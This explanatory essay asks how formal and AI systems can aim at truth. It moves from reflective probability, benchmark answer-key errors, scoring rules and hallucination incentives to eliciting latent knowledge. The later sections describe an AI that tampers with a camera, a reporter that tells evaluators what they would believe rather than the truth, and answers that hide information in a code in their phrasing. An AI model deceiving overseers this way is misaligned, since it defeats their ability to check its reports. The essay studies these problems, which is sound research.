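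The proof shows that such a *P* exists but not how to calculate it. *A limit computable self reflective distribution* later described one that a program can approach by revising its guesses. The guesses eventually get arbitrarily close, but there is no general way to tell when they are close enough. For a theory as strong as arithmetic, no program can compute such a *P* to a known accuracy, because it could then be used to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

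*P* is also wrong about its own probability for *G*, the sentence that caused the trouble. Under the weaker rule, *P*(*G*) is 1, so *P* is certain that *P*(*G*) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on without end. But *P* is also certain of *G*, and therefore certain that *P*(*G*) is below 1. No ordinary number is above all of those fractions and still below 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that *P* gives zero probability to every complete theory in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and *P* takes ordinary values. A weaker kind of probability avoids the problem by dropping the rule that lets certainty about each of infinitely many claims carry over to all of them together.

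*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that *P* must also assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of its own rule. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in a different system, where adding the principle that whoever is certain of a claim is certain of being certain leads to a contradiction. So the loophole allows a language to be used to describe its own probabilities consistently, but it doesn't supply a working test of truth. In its later work on logical induction, MIRI sought probabilities that a computer can calculate.

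### Specifications and needs

Engineers face a similar gap between a formal statement and what its author meant. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the need. The Lean proof about misdefined primes would pass verification but fail validation.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a failure of verification. The specification required ground software to report the thrusters' effect in newton-seconds, but the software used pound-force seconds, which made the numbers about 4.45 times too small. The navigators therefore miscalculated the spacecraft's path, and it came too close to Mars. Testing the software's output against the specification would have exposed the mistake.

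In 1993 a Lufthansa airliner ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two people died, although its software had done what the specification required. To prevent reverse thrust and the panels that help a plane brake from activating in the air, the designers had the software check for signs that the plane was on the ground, such as weight on both main landing-gear legs. The plane touched down on one leg first, on a very wet runway, and about nine seconds passed before the other leg took its weight. This delay contributed to the accident. Checking the software against the specification could not have prevented it, because the specification didn't allow for such a landing.

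Verification is still very useful. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler they tested. One compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation is correct, and its errors were all in parts the proof did not cover.

No proof can show that a specification captures the need behind it, because a need is not a formal statement. Engineers check this with trials, prototypes, user reports and studies of accidents. Each of these methods can miss something, but they provide information that the people who wrote the specification did not have.

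### Measuring without the true value

Measurement is less direct than it looks, because scientists can compare a thermometer only with other instruments, not with the true temperature. They therefore make measurements traceable, which means linking each instrument to an agreed standard through an unbroken chain of comparisons, and they state the uncertainty at every link. For example, a shop might check its scales against test weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate weights, and so on up to the standard for the kilogram.

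From 1889 to 2019 the standard for the kilogram was a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Its mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, so it could not be wrong. But when scientists compared it with its official copies, the masses had drifted apart by about 50 micrograms over a century. They could not tell whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it. In 2019 they redefined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a quantity in quantum physics that should be the same everywhere. Any laboratory with suitable equipment can now produce the standard, and laboratories can check their results against one another.

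To state an uncertainty, a scientist lists the possible sources of error and estimates the size of each. Suppose that a chemist weighs a sample and gets 250.0 grams. She estimates an uncertainty of 0.3 grams from the calibration of the scales and 0.4 grams from the random variation between readings, both as standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel, so she doesn't simply add them. She adds their squares and takes the square root:

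$$u = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$$

If the total error follows a normal distribution, an interval of two standard deviations on each side will contain the true value about 95% of the time. She therefore reports 250.0 ± 1.0 grams.

Averaging 16 readings would reduce the random error from 0.4 to 0.1 grams but leave the calibration error at 0.3. The combined uncertainty would be about 0.32 grams, and more readings on the same scales could never bring it below 0.3. For a single reading, if the two errors always went in the same direction and in proportion, the combined uncertainty would be 0.7 grams instead of 0.5. The calculation depends on the errors being independent, just as combining witnesses or replications depends on their independence.

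It also depends on the chemist having thought of every important source of error. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the best measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was wrong by about four times his stated uncertainty. But because he had stated one, physicists with better methods could see that the difference was more than ordinary random variation and that the earlier work contained an error nobody had allowed for.

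### When the answer key is wrong

AI benchmarks need the same treatment, because their answer keys contain errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and reported that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Errors in an answer key add noise to scores and also bias them against correct answers. If 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 90%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the key.

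Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from an open-source software project. The model writes a fix, and the fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. The name includes "Verified" because human developers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. For example, a test may require a function to have a particular name that the bug report never mentions, so it rejects a working fix that uses a different name.

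OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes high scores hard to interpret, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the unmentioned name, whereas a different correct fix may fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. In 2026, it also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind.

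These corrections were possible because people could check the answer keys independently. A mathematician can solve a FrontierMath problem again without looking at the recorded answer, and a programmer can read a fault report, run a rejected fix and see that it removes the fault. Repeated failures by strong models also helped auditors find the problems most worth checking. The corrections still required someone who had access to the material and was willing to change the key. Anyone can download the problems and tests in SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath private so that models can't learn the answers, which leaves outsiders less able to find mistakes.

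OpenAI had an interest in the result of its audit because flawed tests had been lowering its own models' scores. The audit also covered only 138 problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Problems with overly lenient tests would probably not have been included, because those tests would have let faulty fixes pass.

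## Can a system aim at truth without knowing everything?

The people who corrected FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified could work out the right answers themselves. On many questions nobody can, yet correcting a system towards the truth seems to require someone who already knows it. Meno raises an early version of this problem in Plato's *Meno*, when he asks Socrates how he can search for something without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

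### Fallibilism

Popper compared truth to a mountain summit hidden in cloud. A climber may be unable to tell whether she is on the main summit or a lesser peak beside it. But she can often tell that she hasn't reached the summit yet, such as when a rock wall rises above her. She can aim for the summit even though she will never have proof that she has reached it.

This is fallibilism, the view that one can have good grounds for a belief that may still turn out false. Peirce named it in the 1890s. He thought absolute certainty was out of reach, but that inquiry tends to correct itself because a false belief about the world keeps leading to surprises. The neutrino measurements were corrected this way. Nobody had a list of true neutrino speeds to compare them with, but a second detector with its own timing equipment was enough to show that something was wrong with the first.

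Meno's question therefore has a partial answer. To correct a mistake, people need a test that the mistake would probably fail, and they can have one without knowing the right answer. The answer is partial because people might reject one false theory after another without getting closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes three ideas that are hard to reconcile: inquiry aims at the truth, it makes progress, and its theories are usually false and are replaced by other false theories. All three can be right only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Quine objected in 1960 that "nearer than" makes sense for numbers but not for theories.

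### Closer to the truth

Quine's objection doesn't affect simple cases. The solar system has eight planets, so "There are nine planets" is closer to the truth than "There are nine billion planets". But scientists also want to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is a better approximation than Newton's, even if Einstein's is false too, and no single number measures how far a theory is from the truth.

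Under the definition Popper gave in the early 1960s, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if every true consequence of B also follows from A, every false consequence of A also follows from B, and A does better on at least one of these counts. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another under this definition.

The proof is short. Suppose A is false, so it has some false consequence *f*. There are two ways for A to do better than B:

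1. A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Then "*a* and *f*" also follows from A. It is false, because *f* is, and it doesn't follow from B, because *a* doesn't. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Then "if *f*, then *g*" follows from B. Logicians count it as true, because *f* is false. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

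Either way, A fails the definition. For example, "There are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest" looks better than "There are nine planets" because it adds a truth, but the combined sentence is itself an added falsehood.

Popper considered measuring a theory's closeness to the truth by counting only its true consequences. That would make any false theory better the more it claims, so "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), he eventually replied that science didn't need a precise definition of closeness to the truth. He had never expected a test for it either. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, quotes him as saying that there can be no criterion for applying the idea, "any more than there is one for the notion of truth".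 People can use an idea without defining it, but then they have little to go on when they disagree about which theory is closer to the truth.

Tichý proposed measuring similarity instead. Suppose that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. A complete forecast is as far from the truth as the number of these three conditions it gets wrong. An incomplete forecast leaves several possibilities open, and one natural rule is to average their distances:

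| Forecast | True? | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 |
| Either hot or not hot | Yes | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | No | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 |

This ranks false forecasts sensibly, and it puts a nearly right forecast ahead of a true one that says nothing.

Miller replied that the ranking depends on the choice of words. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Tomorrow will then be hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and anyone can translate each forecast into these terms:

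| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Some philosophers answer that "rainy" names a real feature of the world and "Minnesotan" doesn't. This is plausible for weather but hard to apply to theories in physics, where people can choose different quantities as basic. A more modest answer is to choose the questions in advance. A farmer who needs to know about rain has a reason to count mistakes about rain, and once she has chosen her questions, the number of mistakes in a forecast doesn't depend on her opinion. Closeness to the truth then makes sense for a given set of questions, which is enough for scoring an AI but less than Popper wanted.

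Even with a good measure of distance from the truth, learning something true can take a person further from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, then learns that there are more than 7 and concludes that there are 100. Since there are actually 8, her average error rises from 46.5 planets to 92. An accurate document could mislead an AI with false beliefs in the same way.

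There is also the problem that nobody can measure the distance to an unknown truth. But people can estimate it. If *d*(A, C) is how far claim A would be from the truth if C were the case, the expected distance is

$$\sum_i P(C_i)\, d(A, C_i)$$

where the sum covers all the possibilities and *P* is the probability of each given the evidence. Suppose a surveyor gives a mountain a 30% chance of being 4,000 metres high, 40% of being 4,100 and 30% of being 4,200. The claim that it is 4,100 metres high is probably false, but its expected error is only 60 metres, compared with 100 metres for either of the others. She therefore has a good reason to put 4,100 on the map.

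The estimate is only as good as the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a case in which expected closeness to the truth eventually converges on actual closeness. The case assumes a simple language with finitely many kinds of thing, a particular way of setting the initial probabilities, and evidence that eventually includes an example of every kind that exists. We can rarely be sure of such conditions in real inquiry, so we need some way to check the probabilities themselves.

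### Scoring against outcomes

Squared error penalises incoherent credences and can also measure how good a forecaster's probabilities are. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, and forecasters now call it the Brier score. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and announces *r*. Her expected score is

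$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = r^2 - 1.4r + 0.7 = (r-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The square can't be negative, and it is zero only if *r* is 0.7. Announcing 50% or 90% would raise her expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and announcing 100% would raise it to 0.30. For any belief *p*, the same steps give an expected score of (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so she always gets the best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability she actually believes.

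Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and others have favoured variants of the idea that a belief is better the smaller the unsquared difference between its strength and the truth. Suppose a forecaster were penalised by that difference and believed an event was 70% likely. Her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she reported 70% and 0.30 if she claimed to be certain, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

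The judge who works out a Brier score doesn't need to know the real chance of rain, only whether it rained. The judge can even find out which of two forecasters is closer to that chance. Suppose that on certain days the chance of rain is really 65%, which nobody knows, and that one forecaster always says 70% and the other 50%. Their expected scores are

$$(0.70 - 0.65)^2 + 0.2275 = 0.23 \qquad (0.50 - 0.65)^2 + 0.2275 = 0.25$$

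The 0.2275 is the same for both forecasters because it comes from the uncertainty of the weather. Over enough days, the first forecaster will almost certainly be ahead by about 0.02. Someone who doesn't know the truth can therefore use these scores to correct a system towards it. This requires outcomes that eventually become known, so it can't directly test a claim like the one about rain in Paris ten thousand years ago.

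A forecaster can also use the score to decide whether to look for more evidence. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of having pneumonia, for an expected score of 0.25. A test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, would move her estimate to either 80% or 20%, and her expected score would fall to 0.16. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good proved that a rational person making a practical decision likewise can't expect to do worse by getting free information before choosing. The planet example is consistent with this result because learning a truth made things worse in that case, even though the expected outcome of learning it was no worse.

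Lopez-Paz points out that a model's accuracy can rise while its training loss gets worse. Accuracy can also rise while the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, gets worse. Suppose a model assigns a 49% probability to the right answer on each of two yes-or-no questions. It gets both wrong, with an average Brier score of 0.26. If retraining changes these probabilities to 51% and 1%, the model gets one question right, but its average score worsens to 0.61.

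### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency of being right. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she says 70%, and likewise for every other number she uses. This is easy to achieve without knowing anything about tomorrow. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and compare three forecasters:

| Forecaster | What they say | What happens | Calibrated? | Brier score |
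|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | Rain on 30 of 100 days | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 20 days | Rain on 18 of them | Yes | 0.12 |
| | 15% on 80 days | Rain on 12 of them | | |
| Carla | 100% on the same 20 days | Rain on 18 of them | No | 0.14 |
| | 0% on the other 80 | Rain on 12 of them | | |

Ann always states the base rate, which is how often it rains in general. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't help anyone decide which day to hold a picnic. Carla is badly calibrated but much more useful, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

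The Brier score accounts for both qualities. It equals the uncertainty of the weather, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating the days. The uncertainty is 0.21 for all three. Ben and Carla each receive a reward of 0.09, and Carla receives a penalty of 0.02 for claiming certainty. A developer who reported only calibration would rank Ann above Carla.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence from 2022 that larger language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice benchmark after pretraining but much less so after further training. A model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may still guess when it has to produce its own answer, and newer models often do. According to the technology site Live in the Future, GPT-5.5,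 released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which was then a record. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten instead of declining.

Models have come close to the best human forecasters at predicting real events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported an average Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for a group of expert human forecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested. Much stronger models have come out since, so the experts may no longer be ahead.

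### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an influential explanation of confident mistakes. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns pretraining. A model can't learn a birthday from a pattern, as it can learn spelling. It either has enough evidence about that person or it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues prove that such gaps lead to mistakes even if the training text contains no errors. They compare producing valid answers with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid:

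$$\text{rate of wrong answers} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{rate of misjudgements} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid answers, |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and the misjudgements are counted on an equal mixture of valid and wrong answers. For a birthday, the fraction is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. When both are small, a model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones must produce many wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

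Good calibration leads to more falsehoods because δ concerns the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not its confidence in its answers. Most sentences that begin "She was born on" continue with a date, so a good predictor of text supplies one, even if the date is wrong. A model that output "I don't know" instead would predict text less well, but its confidence in its answers could be perfectly calibrated.

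OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. This is compatible with a 2024 proof, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count as one whenever there is an answer to give.

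The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that thinks its best guess has a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing raises its expected score however unsure it is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give some, but its instructions suggested that an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair-looking answer with errors. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores.

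### Making "I don't know" pay

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. Giving a fraction *t* of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer has the same effect. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance tests and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

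A single threshold shows only which side of it the model's confidence is on. Asking each question at many thresholds reveals much more. If a model has confidence *r* in an answer and responds whenever *r* exceeds the credit for declining, then its average score over all credits from 0 to 1 is

$$\frac{1+g}{2} - \frac{(r-g)^2}{2}$$

where *g* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is half the Brier score. Penalties for guessing and proper scoring rules are therefore closely related, although the first looks like an exam policy and the second like statistics.

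Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work in *Nature*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The published scores imply these results:

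| Model | Right, wrong, declined (%) | With the agreement check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer judged only on accuracy would leave it out. The check still left many errors, as one would expect from a method that asks the same model twice.

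When the researchers told the models the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still far too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it should have answered only when at least 75% sure.

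These experiments show which methods each kind of grading favours, but not how much of the problem grading has caused, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different rules and compared them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical objection, that users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. An error about how many people a lift can carry matters more than one about what an acronym stands for, and a useful assistant must often work out for itself how serious an error would be.

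Benchmarks have adopted such scoring only in part. Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and added it to its main index of model ability in January 2026. The benchmark deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, asks models for their confidence and reports calibration alongside accuracy, but its main score gives no credit for "I don't know". The *Nature* paper reports that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade answers only as right or wrong.

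*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (September 2026) reports coverage, the share of questions a model answers, together with risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. By the figures above, GPT-5 had 93% coverage and 47% risk without the agreement check, and 56% coverage and 25% risk with it. Which is better depends on the purpose. Someone writing a pub quiz might prefer the higher coverage, while a pharmacist would probably find even a 25% risk too high.

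### Logical omniscience

A reasoner can be ignorant of what follows from its own beliefs, as well as of facts about the world. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, but nobody has worked it out, so it seems sensible to give a 7 a probability of 10%. The ordinary rules of probability forbid this because they require a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it is certain of. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no finite reasoner has it.

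*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences, which works as follows:

1. A program proves theorems one after another and adds them to a public list.
2. Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.
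3. Traders look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is a program that has to make its decision reasonably quickly.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. To work these out, one considers every way of calling sentences true or false that fits the public list and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not".
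5. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose a market keeps offering shares that each pay $1 if a particular digit of π is 7, and keeps pricing them at 20 cents. The digits are too far along for anyone to calculate in time. If one in ten of them is a 7, a trader can sell a share, wait for somebody to calculate the digit, and then sell another. The trader will make an average of 10 cents a share, and its total profit will grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this, so it must eventually stop overpricing the shares. If no quick program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices will settle around 10 cents on average.

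*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, states that a program can compute such prices for any list of theorems. Roughly, the program goes through all possible traders, admitting one more each day, and limits how much each can lose. It then combines them into a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader can't make a significant profit. None of the individual traders can get rich unless the combined trader does.

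Over time, the price of every provable sentence approaches 1 and that of every refutable sentence approaches 0. In the limit, the prices of a sentence and its denial add up to 1, and a sentence like Gödel's, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, has a price strictly between 0 and 1. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one near 1 as soon as it appears, even if proving it takes far longer. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how this differs from a market in proofs. If shares paid out only when somebody proved a sentence, the price would measure whether it is provable. In Garrabrant's market, a share in a sentence and a share in its denial are together always worth a dollar, even if neither has a proof.

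These guarantees come with no useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are altered on any finite number of days. Someone could replace the first trillion days of prices with random numbers, and the market would still meet the definition. Traders might profit from those prices, but only by a finite amount. Nobody could add a general deadline, because no program can calculate when each price will be close to its final value. The same limit applies to Christiano and colleagues' self-describing probabilities.

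The known algorithm is also far too slow for any interesting problem. Logical induction is therefore evidence that a limited reasoner can improve its mathematical beliefs without first knowing all their consequences, but it isn't a method for building such a reasoner.

### When forecasters come to agree

Two reasoners who start with different opinions can come to agree about the future, even if they never find out who was right at the start. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this for Bayesians, people who hold probabilities and revise them by the standard rule as evidence arrives. If two Bayesians see the same evidence and agree on what is possible, each should be certain that the gap between their forecasts will shrink toward zero.

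Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Alice gives the 70% rate a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so Alice's forecast of heads on the next toss is 66% and Bob's is 34%. They then see 14 heads and 6 tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% rate by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so both multiply their odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 879. Alice is now practically certain that the rate is 70%, and Bob is 99% sure. Their forecasts of heads on the next toss are now 70.0% and 69.6%.

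Suppose Dan gave the 70% coin a probability of zero. Zero times 879 is still zero, so he will keep forecasting 30% no matter how many heads he sees. LatGPT would have the same problem if it gave zero probability to the Earth moving.

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because it covers the whole infinite future. If Eve is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time and Frank is certain that it does so 60% of the time, both consider every finite series of tosses possible. But Eve is sure that the share of heads will approach a half in the long run, which Frank considers impossible, so their forecasts never converge. The theorem also doesn't limit how much evidence people need, which can be arbitrarily large if they start far enough apart.

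Alice and Bob can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose the coin is actually fair, a possibility neither of them considered. The surplus of heads or tails will tend to grow, so most of the time they will both be nearly certain of the same biased coin and forecast close to 70% or close to 30%. Each such forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%, so their error would eventually be visible in their record.

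## Does training on these tests produce a system that seeks truth?

A developer can use a forecasting record to find mistakes, and can also use the score as a reward in training. The reward makes high-scoring answers more frequent, but those answers are not always true. Suppose a developer trains a system to forecast rain and scores it against a gauge under a leaking gutter. The system will score best by forecasting what the gauge collects, including the drips from the gutter. If the gutter starts to leak only after training, a system that has learned to forecast the gauge and one that has learned to forecast rain will have identical training records, so the developer won't know which one she has.

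### What the judge can't see

AI-safety researchers call a version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly predicts the video after tampering probably represents the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using those calculations, and score its answers against the judgements of people watching the videos.

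Training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?":

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
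|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering with the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training examples include only the first two situations, both reporters get perfect scores. Adding the third is worse, because the honest answer then counts as a mistake.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves both points in general. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system with the best possible score imitates the evaluator. For example, if a reviewer of programs always misses one type of bug, a system that predicts the reviewer's verdict will outscore one that is always right. Errors in a benchmark's answer key have the same effect. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either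 an honest system or an imitator. Both do equally well on everything the training covers, so a method that selects only for performance can't distinguish them.

The second proof assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over another that performs equally well. Real training methods produce some systems more easily than others, and they might happen to favour honest ones. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training could still produce an honest system. The proof also doesn't cover methods that examine how a system arrives at its answers.

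### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center look for a remedy through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce the human simulator. One plausible counterexample defeats a method, because they want a method that would still work on AI far more capable than people. A counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail on current systems.

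Some proposals are meant to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead imitate a very careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

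AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computing than training it did. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way. In the worst case, the predictor might not use any concept that corresponds to "diamond", so even people who had learned to predict as it does would have trouble labelling the examples.

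Other proposals keep the same labels but penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

| What the developer penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, but not a whole model of a person | If the predictor's concepts are strange enough, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of a person |
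| Computing time | It can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
| Waiting for the finished video | It can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs | If the robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe becomes clear before what is true |
| Ignoring differences the camera doesn't show | It distinguishes a stolen diamond from a safe one even if the videos are identical | It can use those differences to pick a story at random from all the stories that fit the video |
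| Abrupt changes of answer | Its answer stays the same when a theft becomes slightly too quick to see | A tiny change in the predictor's internal state, such as adding "not" to a sentence, may represent a big change in the world |
| Answers that don't help a second AI | True answers contain useful information | It can pass on the same information in a code hidden in its phrasing |

The last three rows come from a competition described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The centre received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, some of it for proposals to which it had found counterexamples. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress within a year. More than four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* clarified the problem but offered no solution.

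*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on examples from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging the answer. The model might learn how answers change as evaluation improves and extend that pattern to the ideal case. But no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training examples, so the model might instead learn to satisfy a more careful version of the same fallible evaluators.

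### Rewards from a checker

Developers can avoid relying on human judgement by training on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, and the program compares its final answer with a known one or runs its code on a set of tests. A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. This works well in mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

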